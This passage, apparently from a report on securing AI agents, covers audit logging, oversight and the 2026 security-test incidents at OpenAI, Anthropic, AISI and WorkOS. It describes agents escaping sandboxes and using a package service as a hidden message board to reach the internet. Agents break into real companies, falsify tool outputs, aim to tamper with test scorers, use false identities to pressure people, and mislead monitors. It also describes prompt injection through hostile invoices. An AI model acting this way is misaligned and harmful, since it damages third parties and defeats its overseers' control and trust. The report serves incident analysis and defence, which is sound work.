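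A model's summary of its work is the weakest evidence of what it did, because a hijacked or mistaken model can write a false one. The harness's logs are more dependable, but an agent with a shell on the same computer may be able to access them. Kodathala's gateway avoids this by running on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials.

The gateway also links each tool call to an instruction. Users sign their messages, and every call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message in the session. This shows which request the agent was working on, but not that the request caused the call. If malicious instructions in an invoice lead the assistant to add a false entry, the gateway will still link that call to the manager's legitimate instruction to process the day's mail.

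An independent log is only useful if calls go through the enforcement point. In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, the model used the programs' built-in shell, file and web tools whenever they were left on and never called the gateway, so the gateway's log had no record of those actions.

Even when a call passes through a gateway, its outcome may differ from what the log suggests. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence of identity, delegation, authorization, execution and audit, because each supports a different claim. A record that the policy allowed an entry of 7,400 doesn't prove that the ledger saved it. By default, Kodathala's gateway only approves or refuses a call, and other software carries it out.

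The company can cover these gaps by comparing the logs. Suppose the enforcement point approved 41 entries on Tuesday and the ledger saved 42. Either someone added an entry by hand or the agent bypassed the checks. If the ledger saved 40, one approved call failed or got lost. Both systems must store the same number for each call so that staff can find the call or entry that has no match.

Logs on both sides are also useful between companies. If the invoice assistant asks Harlow Paper's agent about a bill, the two companies may later disagree about the answer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a system in which both parties sign the record of each exchange, so neither can alter it alone. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the system's checks added less than 0.02% to the running time, since calls to the models took up nearly all of that time.

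Zhou also wants to verify that an agent really used the model named in the record. One way is to run the recorded inputs through the declared model again and compare the outputs. If an agent deviates from its declared model in a share *ε* of cases, it passes *n* randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For that probability to be at least *α*, the deviation must satisfy

*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

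With *α* = 0.05 and 100 passed checks, the limit is about 3%. The method works less well for models that answer the same prompt differently each time. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the consistency of their repeated answers varied by a factor of 5.8.

### Visibility beyond one company

Investigators outside the company may need information too, for example if many firms use agents that share a fault. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It examines three ways to get this information: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring of its activity, and activity logs for later study.

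Different parties can supply different parts of this information. The deployer, which runs the agent and offers it to users, can usually see all its inputs and outputs. A tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. The ledger firm could report that the assistant added 200 entries in a minute, but it couldn't tell which email had prompted them. Some people run agents on their own hardware without a deployer. For large-scale operations of this kind, Chan and colleagues look to the companies that rent out computing power for this information.

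Some harms only show up over long periods or across many companies. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decision and later assesses the people it hired. Each decision might look reasonable even if years of decisions together reveal a bias. Sub-agents are also hard to trace, because investigators had no general method for detecting that an agent had created one. A chain of delegated tokens helps detect sub-agents, but only those that the harness starts through the official route.

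More detailed logs are more informative but also more intrusive, so Chan and colleagues call for more research on these measures rather than immediate adoption.

### Stopping the agent in time

A record limits harm only if someone reads it and can stop the agent while there is still harm to prevent. Let *r* be the most damage the agent can do per day, *t*₁ the time until someone notices a problem and *t*₂ the time it then takes to stop the agent. Then

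damage before the agent stops ≤ *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂).

The invoice assistant's tool policy limits new entries to 60,000 a day. If the bookkeeper checks the entries every evening and can shut the assistant off at once, a hijacker can enter at most 60,000 in false invoices. With a check every Friday, the limit is 300,000 over five working days. Without the daily cap, neither schedule would guarantee a limit.

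Delays at either stage can defeat the purpose. An alert at midnight doesn't help if the only person who can revoke the assistant's access is asleep. Chan and colleagues warn that agents can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices. For fast or irreversible actions, the monitor has to be able to pause the agent without waiting for a person, and it will sometimes pause legitimate work.

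Delaying the harmful effect also helps. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) pairs incident reporting with rollbacks, which are tools that void or undo an agent's actions. The company can't undo an email that the finance director has already read, but it can cancel a false ledger entry without losing money until it pays the supplier. If it pays on Fridays, a full check on Thursday can catch a false entry from Monday before any money leaves.

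### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system (or have one developed) and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their work. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
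|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, it doesn't list fields, require tamper evidence or specify what should write the log.

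The six-month period for keeping logs in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* is a minimum. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. A company that deletes logs after six months could meet the minimum and still be unable to explain an eleven-month-old decision in an annual audit.

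Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and must suspend its use.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they apply to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market or in service before its date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission may relax Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

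Annex III covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall within these areas, but the invoice assistant probably doesn't.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. Many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody really exercised. If the manager approves an unusually large invoice, an ordinary log records the click but not whether the manager opened the scan. Regulators haven't necessarily adopted this reading, and recording how people supervise would mean monitoring employees more closely. But the paper identifies evidence an investigator would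 want.

### When the record looks normal

If a hostile email leads the assistant to enter a false invoice for 1,900 from an approved supplier, the record will show a valid credential, an allowed call and a saved entry, just as it did for the previous one. A reviewer can use the source line to trace the invoice to the email, but first needs a reason to doubt the entry.

Zhou's records contain hashes of each step's inputs and outputs, which can help investigators find where hostile text entered a chain of agents. Zhou tested this on recorded attacks, so the test shows that the method can explain a known incident, not that it can discover an unknown one. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before they reach the model. A small, fast model can do this. Inspection adds a delay and misses some attacks, but it happens early enough to prevent harm.

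### Sandboxes that hide activity

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs and files on their computers for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. Claude's code ran in a virtual machine to isolate it from the computer, so the security software could detect only a single process and not the activity inside it.

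Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. An agent could finish a harmful task before anyone collected the log.

If a company installs its security software inside the virtual machine, code that takes control of the machine can switch the software off. A monitor at the boundary is harder to disable. The network proxy and the tools outside the sandbox can report each request as it happens, but they can't detect work that stays inside, such as the reconciliation agent altering a spreadsheet. It is probably best to use both, and to treat it as an alarm if the security software inside the machine suddenly stops reporting.

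### More records than people can read

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to document their own activities in detail, which human workers rarely do. But agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. If a company runs 50 agents that each make 400 tool calls a day, it collects 20,000 records a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people.

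Random sampling is better at catching repeated errors than single ones. A reviewer who reads 5% of the records has a 5% chance of finding one false entry. If there are 20 false entries, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company can do better by checking every action that would be costly or hard to reverse, and sampling the rest. For the invoice assistant, that might mean reading every entry above 5,000 and the first invoice from each new supplier. An attacker who learns the rule can stay below the threshold, so the sample still has to include small amounts.

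### Private data and hostile text in logs

A log detailed enough to explain the assistant's mistakes also contains suppliers' prices, bank details and whatever else people send to the mailbox. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. Kodathala's gateway encrypts this content. If someone has a legal right to have their data erased, the gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the rest of the row. The hash chain can remain valid if it covers a hash of the content instead of the content itself.

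A plain hash may still reveal the data. An invoice total has few plausible values, so an insider can hash every amount up to 10,000 and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this, and the company can delete that value along with the content. Once both are deleted, nobody can recover the amount, including an investigator who needs it to explain a wrong payment.

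Logs can also expose new readers to an attack. After the exercise in which an employee pasted a hostile prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt in its Slack channels to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a canary string to the thread. This distinctive text would show if an agent had picked up the prompt.

The same risk arises when a company uses a model to search logs that are too long for people to read, because the model reads every hostile email the invoice assistant received. The company can limit the danger by giving the model no tools and letting it return only record numbers for a person to look up. A hostile email could still cause the model to leave that email's record off the list.

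## What held and what failed in the security tests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during security tests. Such tests measure how well a model can break into computers, so that developers can decide which safeguards it needs before release. Testers switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the model's full ability. This removes much of what keeps the probability of harm, *p*, low, so preventing harm depends mostly on the limits outside the model.

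### OpenAI: many agents, one package service

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, asks a model to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a package service inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research workloads used the same credential for this service. The service could fetch packages from outside, so a path existed from the sandbox to the internet:

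sandbox → package service → internet.

The network rules blocked the direct route. On the indirect route, only the package service's own software stood between the agents and the internet.

In May, agents in training runs began using the service to leave each other notes. The first was a request for a missing file. The shared credential let agents write to the service as well as download from it, so they didn't have to break anything. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around then. The main events followed over the next two months.

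| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under heavy use by agents. Responders find the break-in and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume with a rebuilt service |
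| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | Another alert leads responders to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking there for answers to their test. They used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain administrator access and copy private data and code. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, in its forensic analysis, counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds.

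The break-in of 26 June started with the shared credential, but that credential doesn't explain what happened in July. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw the agents had used. The agents found other flaws in the same service, and the notes reappeared on 8 July. Separate identities would have made individual agents easier to trace and cut off, but the service would still have connected the sandboxes to the outside.

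The sandbox failed too. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt even though the sandbox had failed, which is the reason for having both, but the agent got out through the package service instead.

### Two alerts and two kinds of delay

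In June, OpenAI noticed the agents' activity within a day but didn't stop the run. In July, agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on the 8th, and the alert that led to their discovery came at 12:03 on the 19th, eleven and a half days later. Responders then began stopping the tests within six hours.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough by itself. When OpenAI interrupted the tests on 5 July, the agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart because the package service was still in place. But an earlier stop would have given responders two more weeks to find out what the agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know in early July about the agents' message board or what it signified, although responders had described it as part of the activity behind the 27 June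 alert.

The alert of 19 July concerned agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

The two companies then settled the question by comparing records. The agents had stored files in an account on another company's platform, and OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account in its records. The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, since some had been publicly accessible, but all three matches are hard to explain without a common source.

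The records of the agents' own behaviour were less reliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, of about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 96 transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified outputs the reviewers saw were easy to recognise as tests, and the reviewers found no case of an agent altering the master copy of a transcript. Keeping the master copy out of the agents' reach therefore worked, but it still contained the false outputs.

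### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and removed the package service from the research environment. It required every workload in that environment to run in a microVM, and at first denied all outbound connections. It shut down the internal research model behind most of the activity and put its weights into restricted storage. High-risk code now runs behind two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, so that a single failure shouldn't open a way out. To keep agents from changing their own boundaries, OpenAI is adding controls that stop a compromised service from creating new outbound routes.

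OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It says the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it made that assessment. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run.

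Under a new rule, OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network, so the rule would have required them to pause the run. OpenAI is also building tools to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. This will sometimes interrupt legitimate research, but restarting a test is easier than cleaning up after a break-in at another company.

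### Anthropic: a connection that should not have existed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs, all in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm.

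Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a piece of text (the flag) from another machine. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

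The agents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The agents could therefore reach the internet without escaping from anything. Checking every route out of the machines before the tests began would have helped reveal the error, but neither company had done this.

The prompts made things worse by describing the environment incorrectly and setting no limits on where to look for the flag. A model told "you do not have internet access" has a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, which still applies if a misconfigured network makes the original statement false. Neither wording bounds what the model can do, since the model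 may ignore both.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach immediately had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

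The company said it generally ran automated reviews after the tests on only a sample of transcripts, and a sample can easily miss six runs in 141,006. A network alarm for any connection to a public address would have been far more reliable, because an isolated test should never connect to one.

### The incident that the first search missed

The first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic wrote in its later assessment that it had used an AI agent to find the transcripts with possible internet access so it could disclose quickly, and that the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff came across this set in August while assembling material for METR. It included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

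Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four cases again is some evidence that the method works, although Anthropic already had those cases to check it against. Unlike a simple search for addresses, the second pass can be misled by what a model writes. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run has finished, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, accepted its repeated assertions that everything was simulated. Combining network evidence with a model's judgement is therefore safer than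 relying on what an agent wrote.

Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside testing of unreleased models, moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation, and added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

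- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside.
- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model under test first tries to escape, under close supervision, so that testers can repair the weaknesses it finds.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
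- The prompt sets out which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops the run if it goes out of scope.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside the test's scope. This check would have applied to AISI's test.

### AISI: internet access on purpose

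AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access to measure what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have. It ran them in virtual machines, separate from its other systems.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. A few of the other actions had limited effects, but AISI found no real-world harm from them.

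The sandbox worked throughout, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. AISI's mistake was leaving too much internet access open. It had granted access so that agents could download tools, but the same connection let them create accounts, send messages and publish code. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have allowed downloads and blocked most of the rest. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider soon enough.

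The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This was the fastest response in the three cases, but the agents had been active for up to three days by then. The monitoring looked for suspicious traffic in general and wasn't designed to follow a test as it ran, so until the alert the main protection was the caution of strangers who didn't know they were part of a test.

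AISI is adding detailed network controls to these challenges, and its staff will have to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

### The three cases side by side

| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Many workloads shared one credential for the package service | Not a reported cause | Not a reported cause, though an agent invented identities on outside services |
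| Tool limits | Broad tools, and write access to a service meant for downloads | No stated limits on targets | No instruction against contacting outsiders |
| Sandbox | Agents broke out | Agents had no need to break out | Held |
| Network | Direct route blocked, indirect route open | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Records | Early alerts, later matched with Hugging Face's records | Complete enough to find the incidents months later | Traffic alert within about three days |
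| Response | Run continued after the first alert. Tests began stopping within six hours of the decisive one | Tests stopped on the day the review began | All runs ended within an hour of the alert |

The network row comes closest to showing a common cause. Better sandboxes would not have stopped the agents at Anthropic or AISI, which reached real targets through existing connections. At OpenAI, a stronger sandbox would have removed one step but left the package service's own connection in place.

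Tool limits are hard to apply when testing how well a model can attack a system, because the model needs attack tools for the test. Limiting its targets is more practical. A proxy that allows connections only to the test's own machines lets the agent use any tool, but only against those machines.

### Operational failure or model misbehaviour

At first, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in a way its developers don't want. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told it was offline and instructed to attack, so it reasonably took real systems for simulated ones. The most recent of the three models had also stopped once it understood the situation.

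By the end of August, Anthropic no longer regarded the incidents as operational issues alone. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its new assessment of the first three incidents identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

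The evidence for this comes partly from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the recorded run, change what it sees and see what it does next. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual tool outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from real systems. If the model had simply been deceived by a convincing simulation, the copies should have been deceived too.

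The most reassuring part of the first account was that the internal research model stopped its attack, but it continued in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

OpenAI describes its own case as misaligned behaviour under unusual conditions, in which some tasks were impossible, the models were very persistent, and messages from other agents diverted them. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved make up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, and that such behaviour increased during one of the training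 runs used to produce the research model. The operators designed the tasks and the rewards, so even a fault in the model can result from their decisions.

AISI found that in some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution, which may have pushed agents to look elsewhere. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet determine when the agents understood that their actions were real.

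The review by METR and Redwood supports the view that the OpenAI agents weren't merely confused. According to Greenblatt, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They wanted cheating to pass as legitimate work, but they seldom appeared to be trying to deceive people. These conclusions come largely from the agents' written reasoning, so the caution Anthropic learned applies here too, although the agents' actions fit the reasons they gave.

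The review can't settle how much the controls were to blame, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The reviewers took no payment, but they had little time. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the review's opening, reports that three people worked at OpenAI over six days. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the periods in question. When AISI published its report, it was still discussing the scope of a METR review.

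Model behaviour explains why the agents tried to reach outside systems, and the state of the controls explains why they succeeded. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is very likely true. Designers should in any case assume the worst of an agent they have told to attack something. Calling the incidents operational failures is a problem only if developers take it as a reason not to correct the models. Other agents will need internet access to do their jobs, so isolating them isn't an option.

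### Why the tests do not give rates for ordinary use

These counts don't give a general probability that an agent will misbehave. Agents misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (about 8%) and in six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review (about 0.004%). The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second. Mythos 5 appears in both sets, so the gap can't be mainly a difference in the models' character. The two sets of runs differed in how freely agents could reach the internet, what the tasks were and how closely people reviewed them afterwards.

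Neither figure applies to an agent that processes invoices. Both come from tests in which people told a model to attack something and switched off the software that would have intervened. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its products allow, which made them more likely to join the message board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and harness of its commercial products could reduce how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task by more than 100-fold. If the setup alone can change the rate that much, a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test conditions.

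AISI's runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages and accounts for others, which later agents found and used. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions, but some of those nine might not have if the earlier runs had gone normally. AISI says it can't estimate how likely the behaviour would be in other settings.

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation to measure the behaviour more systematically. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. The comparison suggests that the newer models are better, but 30% isn't an estimate of how often they would take such actions against a real company.

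Anthropic also ran its safeguards on records of the three main incidents. The classifiers that come with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. These classifiers make similar incidents less likely in ordinary use. However, the company chose the cases after they happened, and an attack or a new kind of task may not resemble them.

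The rate in ordinary use could still be high enough to matter. A behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks would occur 100 times in 100 million tasks. Agents in ordinary use also work with real credentials and customer data from the start, so they may not have to break into anything to cause damage. The tests show that these models can do such things and sometimes will. Estimating how often would require monitoring ordinary use, with the usual safeguards in place and a known number of tasks.

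### WorkOS: a break-in from the victim's side

A similar incident that autumn affected WorkOS, a company unconnected to the test that sells sign-in and access control software to other businesses. On 30 October, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a customer database, and the company traced it to an internal tool for its sales and support staff. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, published on 2 November, reported that someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework but did not identify the attacker. The company discussed the break-in as part of a rise in attacks by AI agents.

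Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* gave a different explanation. A security researcher's agent had escaped from its test environment during a benchmark run. The researcher read the first bulletin, contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. WorkOS and an independent forensics firm compared the researcher's request details, timestamps and leftover files with the company's logs, and concluded that the researcher's account was true.

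The agent had obtained business contact details, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of customer conversations. WorkOS found no sign that it had reached the company's main product. It identified four gaps in its own controls:

- **Network.** The tool was reachable from the internet, although only employees needed it.
- **Identity.** It accepted a weak, predictable credential that developers had intended for use on their own machines.
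- **Limits on use.** Nothing restricted how many records a caller could request, or how quickly.
- **Monitoring.** The first unauthorised access was on 25 October, but the company noticed only on the 30th, after the bulk copying had finished.

WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but not this one. Once it discovered the problem, it removed public access to the tool, replaced the credentials of connected services and restricted access to its other internal tools.

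A limit on requests would have been particularly useful here because it doesn't depend on recognising an attacker. The agent had a credential that the tool accepted, so each request looked valid on its own. If the tool had allowed only as many lookups per hour as a salesperson makes, copying the records would have taken much longer, and the company might have noticed before the copy was complete.

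WorkOS could confirm the researcher's story from its logs but could not identify the researcher, because the agent carried no identifier linking it to the person running it. The company had to wait for the researcher to come forward. Hugging Face was in a similar position until OpenAI got in touch, and two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic told them; a less honest operator could have stayed silent. WorkOS also has to rely on the researcher's assurance that the data has been deleted and that nobody else received it, because its logs stop at the point where the data left.
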